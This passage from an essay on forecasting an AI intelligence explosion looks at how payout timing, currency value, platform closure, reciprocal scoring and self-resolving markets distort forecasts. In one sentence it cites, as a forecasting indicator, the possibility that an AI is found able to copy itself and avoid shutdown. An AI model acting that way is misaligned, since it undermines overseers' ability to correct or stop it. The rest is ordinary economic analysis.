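The overall weight, w, is an average over the ways YES could happen, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one trader thinks an explosion has a 10% chance of ending in extinction (weight 0), a 50% chance of abundance (0.3) and a 40% chance of a world where money matters more (2). The average is 0.95, so the distortion almost disappears. Another trader gives the same three outcomes 30%, 60% and 10%, and gets an average of 0.38. If both believe an explosion is 30% likely, the first breaks even on YES at a price of 29% and the second at 14%. At any price in between they would trade with each other, and an onlooker would wrongly conclude that they disagreed about how likely an explosion is. Since w can be above or below 1, always adding or always subtracting a few points would not correct the price.

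Traders can avoid much of this by selling early. Someone who buys YES at 30% and sees the price reach 60% in 2028 can sell then, while winnings are still worth what they are now. But somebody has to buy those shares, and that buyer either wants the final payout or hopes to resell them.

### The cost of waiting

Traders may also leave a wrong price alone because the profit from correcting it takes too long to arrive. Suppose a question that resolves in nine years has a 5% chance of resolving YES, but a YES share costs Ṁ0.20. A NO share then costs Ṁ0.80 and is worth Ṁ0.95 on average, a gain of 19%, or about 1.9% a year.

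A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay at most Ṁ0.67 for the NO share, so they wouldn't sell YES below 33%. They also wouldn't buy YES above 3.5%. Any price between these limits can persist even if every trader knows the true probability. For an event with a 60% chance, the same calculation gives a range of 42% to 72%.

On Manifold, a skilled trader can make far more than 4% a year by betting mana on questions that resolve next month instead of tying it up in a long-term question. The site has run a loan system that lets traders borrow against long positions and use the mana elsewhere. This makes waiting easier, but the loans still have to be repaid, and they don't change how much the final payout matters to the trader.

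### Mana, points and the survival of the platforms

The problem of weights also applies to play money, such as Manifold's mana. Mana can't buy food, so abundance wouldn't reduce its value the way it might for real money. People value mana because they enjoy winning, want a place on the leaderboard and can make larger bets with it. All of this depends on other people still caring about Manifold, and they may find other things more interesting after an intelligence explosion.

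Metaculus scores are open to the same distortion. A logarithmic score rewards honesty only if a point is worth the same to the forecaster in both outcomes. If a point after YES is worth w times a point after NO, a forecaster who believes p and reports r gets an expected value of pw ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). This is highest at r = pw/(pw + 1 − p), the same formula as for the price. A forecaster who believed 30% but cared only a fifth as much about their reputation after an intelligence explosion would do best to report about 8%. In practice, many people on Metaculus probably report what they believe, because the stakes are low.

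All these payouts also depend on the platforms surviving. Manifold is about five years old, but the main explosion question runs until 2035, and the Metaculus question on OpenAI's High level may stay open until March 2041. If a site had a 5% chance of closing each year, it would have a 66% chance of lasting eight more years and a 48% chance of lasting until March 2041. At 10% a year, the chances would be 43% and 22%.

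If closure is equally likely in either outcome, it cancels out of w, but it makes waiting for a payout much less attractive. With a 5% annual risk of closure and no refund, the NO share bought for Ṁ0.80 is worth Ṁ0.60 on average, so even a price four times too high isn't worth correcting.

The risk of closure also favours YES on questions with a deadline, because YES can resolve early. If YES would resolve in about four years and NO in eight, the same risk of closure gives winning YES traders an 81% chance of being paid and winning NO traders a 66% chance. That makes w about 1.2, which raises the break-even price to 74% for a trader who believes YES is 70% likely.

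Even if a site survives, it can change what its payouts are worth. Manifold's users could once donate their mana to charity, at about $1 for every Ṁ100. By mid-2024 Manifold had cut the bonuses it gave out and ended these donations, except in a separate currency that a few "prize" questions paid out. Anyone who had bought shares in a question due in 2035, planning to donate the winnings, still had more than ten years to wait and could no longer donate them.

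### Betting on the end of the world

Markets on human extinction are the extreme case, because a trader who buys YES and is right gets nothing. The price should fall as low as the site allows, which on Manifold is 1%. When it stays higher, traders usually have a motive other than profit. A few users with large balances have held some of Manifold's AI extinction markets at the level they want, though they will almost certainly lose mana by doing so. They may want to draw attention to the risk, but then the price measures how much mana they are willing to lose to do that.

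A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4% and the experts' was 3%. Nobody can collect a prize after extinction, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* considers whether this bad incentive produced the low numbers. It largely rejects the idea. Most of the prizes were for persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller, earlier disasters, and guesses about what other participants would say.

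Forecasters also had little to gain from understating such a small probability. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.4% beats one of 3% by only about 4 points on the Metaculus scale. Survival would also be very weak evidence about which forecast was right, because it is only 1.03 times as likely under the first as under the second.

Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 beforehand even if he turns out to be right, and Caplan wins only if the world survives, so he can use his winnings too.

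The bet is a loan as well as a forecast. Caplan earns about 5.5% a year above inflation if the world survives. If Yudkowsky had no use for early money, he would need to put the chance of doom above 50% to expect a gain. That threshold falls to 35% if having the money early is worth 2% a year to him, and to 17% if it is worth 4%. Inferring a bettor's belief from the bet therefore requires knowing their borrowing costs.

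Prepayment also depends on trust, since Caplan needs Yudkowsky to be solvent and willing to pay in 2030. That works between two public figures with reputations to protect, but a site that offered the same terms to anonymous accounts would mostly attract people who didn't intend to pay the money back.

### What interest rates reveal

Financial markets involve far larger sums, and the price of an inflation-protected bond depends directly on payout weights. The bond pays the same amount, adjusted for inflation, however AI develops. If investors expect money to be worth less to them in the future, they will pay less for the bond, which raises its yield, the real interest rate.

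With the numbers used earlier, a 30% chance of a world with a weight of 0.2 gives the bond's payment an average weight of 0.76. To make up for this over ten years, the bond would have to yield about 2.8 percentage points more each year. If the 30% were a chance of extinction, the extra yield would have to be 3.6 points instead.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this logic in January 2023 to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future income, and people who expect to die want to spend their savings. Both behaviors raise real interest rates. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so the three concluded that either such AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and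 Mazlish, 2023), derives the predicted rise in rates from standard theory.

The argument applies whether investors expect aligned or unaligned AI, because both raise rates. But it assumes that money will matter less. If the 30% chance were of a world where money is worth twice as much, the bond's average weight would be 1.3, and investors would accept a yield 2.6 points lower.

Later work suggests that this could happen. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which people's circumstances can differ. In the model, the risk-free rate falls to near zero even as economic growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Economic growth doesn't make everyone richer, and people who fear losing their wages have good reason to save.

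Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, so expecting a lot of it need not raise rates. For instance, people who expect growth to bring treatments that add decades to their lives might save more now to afford them.

Evidence on market reactions also fits poorly with the original argument. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model where everyone is alike, this would mean that impressive new AI models made investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. The fall is easier to explain if AI news can lower interest rates, as in Maresca's model, though other economic news may also have affected yields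 in those weeks.

Another objection is that hardly anyone profits from getting this price right. A reply to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* points out that no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. An investor who is sure of short timelines can bet against long-term bonds, but profits only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. Otherwise the sensible response is to spend more, and one person's spending has no visible effect on the interest rate. Interest rates are therefore weak evidence for an explosion when high and against one when low.

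### Scoring forecasters against each other

If the payout would come too late, a platform could pay forecasters before anyone knows the outcome, but it would then have to score their forecasts against something else.

Payouts could depend on other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if the forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural place to converge.

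Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also converge on answers that aren't their best estimates. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three people who have to forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all do nothing and answer 0. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too.

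The first test asked about things such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices, with answers that would be known within a month. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, and offered $100 to five people in each. In one group the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the truth, and in another to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the winners were drawn at random.

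| How the prizes were awarded | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| At random | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Lower numbers are better, and the unit is the control group's standard deviation. On central forecasts, the two accuracy groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). On the full range, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03), but it beat the control group on both. However, the participants were trying to match a panel of proven experts, which is easier to trust than a rival team that is trying to match the participants in turn.

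A second study did use two rival teams, each of about a dozen proven forecasters. They estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from Covid in 2020, a question that nobody can settle. The teams' rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had deviated by about 15% on average.

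However, teams can agree and still be wrong, and reciprocal scoring rewards them if they all make the same mistake. In August 2020 the same forecasters gave a median forecast of 280,000 US Covid deaths for the year, but the official count was just under 379,000.

This is a serious weakness for questions about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. If two teams of superforecasters had been paid for matching each other, someone who said 50% would have been closer to the truth but lost money. A laboratory employee who knows something the other team can't know is likewise better off ignoring it.

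### A market that resolves itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to give people a reason to reveal such information. They compare each forecast with a later one, whose author has seen all the earlier forecasts and therefore knows more. The market works as follows:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier prediction, adds their own evidence and reports a probability once.
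2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows whether they are last.
3. The final report becomes the reference, r, in place of the true outcome.
4. The last k participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for moving the prediction towards the reference, or loses money for moving it away.

The payment for changing the prediction from *old* to *new* is:

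r × ln(new / old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))

Suppose the prediction is 30% and a participant finds evidence for YES of a type that is right 70% of the time. The starting odds are 3 to 7 and the evidence multiplies them by 7/3, so the participant's honest probability is 50%. If they report 50% and the market pays Ṁ100 times the formula, they win about Ṁ26 if the final report is 70% and lose about Ṁ8 if it is 30%.

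A participant who expects later reports to be honest should expect the final report to equal their own belief on average, because they can't predict whether new evidence will raise or lower it. An honest report of 50% therefore earns about Ṁ9 on average. Leaving the prediction at 30% earns nothing, and exaggerating to 70% earns nothing on average, as long as the exaggeration doesn't influence the final report.

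The flat fee for the last k participants limits that influence. Someone who reported just before the end could move the reference towards their own number, but one false report makes little difference after enough people have added independent evidence. The paper's formula requires k to be at least 6 when each person's evidence simply points to YES or NO and is right 70% of the time. It requires a larger k when the evidence varies more finely in strength, because small exaggerations are then harder to correct.

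The market would average 14 scored participants and six on a flat fee if it had a 1/20 chance of ending after each report. Each participant would then have a 26% chance of receiving the flat fee instead of being scored. The main explosion question has 15 traders, which is roughly the right number for this, but the hardware question has two, so both would get the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest and believes the others are too. There are other equilibria, such as one in which all participants repeat the first number. Nobody then improves on anyone else's prediction, so they all earn zero. This gives them a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

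The proof depends on five assumptions:

- Participants are rational, don't mind risk and know this about each other.
- They would all agree on the probability if they had the same evidence.
- Different evidence always leads to a different probability, so others can work out what someone knows from their report.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
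- Nobody's evidence is extremely strong or almost worthless.

Traders betting on recursive self-improvement mostly read the same announcements and the same METR charts, so twenty reports may contain only three or four independent pieces of evidence. They also disagree when they have the same evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics work together for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

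Such disagreement gives traders a reason to misreport their beliefs. A trader who believes an intelligence explosion has a 60% chance, but expects later traders to be mostly sceptics and therefore expects a final report of about 35%, profits most by reporting 35%.

Manipulation is another danger. In a market that simply pays out at its closing price, one rich trader can push the price wherever they like just before the end, and nobody earns anything by pushing it back. Random stopping makes this harder, but if five of 20 participants are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the final report is still high, at about one in four. If that report is a false 99%, the honest participant who moved the prediction from 30% to 50% would win Ṁ50, while one who had honestly moved it from 50% to 30% would lose Ṁ50. A manipulator with a second account could use it to take the winning side. Using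 the average of the last five reports as the reference would cut the influence of a single false report to a fifth.

Nobody has shown that the design works in practice, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on paying traders according to the market's own price, which is Mowshowitz's fallback for undecidable questions. It describes a market that predicted whether scientific results would replicate and was right about 75% of them. The organisers paid out at the final prices because the replications took too long. But the market's accuracy is not evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected the replications to determine their payouts.

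That example suggests a compromise in which a platform could leave some chance that the real outcome will settle the question. Traders would then have a reason to consider what is true as well as what other traders think. This wouldn't help with an intelligence explosion that arrives without warning, because earlier forecasts would contain no sign of it.

### Nearer questions and standing judges

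A more conventional remedy is to bet on something that happens sooner. Traders would wait three years instead of eight for a question on whether the doubling time of software efficiency will shorten by the end of 2029, and mana and reputations would probably still be worth about what they are now when it paid out.

A market on an indicator doesn't score the indicator's connection to the explosion. Suppose the indicator has a 25% chance of coming true, and an explosion by 2035 has a 60% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 30%. The market scores only the 25%, so the other two numbers, which largely determine the result, remain somebody's opinion.

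Good indicators are also hard to find. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds about AI catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. The gap was in forecasts of catastrophe, not self-improvement, and an indicator more closely tied to the intelligence explosion might do better.

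Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. When 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

The last option is a resolution council, a standing panel of trusted people who give their best judgment when no official source exists. It could issue its rulings on scheduled dates. In January 2030, for example, it might declare a 40% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2035, and each YES share would then pay Ṁ0.40. A charity could fund the panel in advance so that it wouldn't depend on one website's business.

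The 2022 tournament's question on when AGI will exist resolves when one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, affirms that it does. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and experts gave it 9%. A council of several people would depend less on one person's definition or health, but traders would still be forecasting its members' opinions, with all the difficulties of creator-judged markets. If a council ruled in 2030 on a question about 2035, it might know little more than the traders, who would be paid on time but for predicting the council's forecast rather than the outcome.
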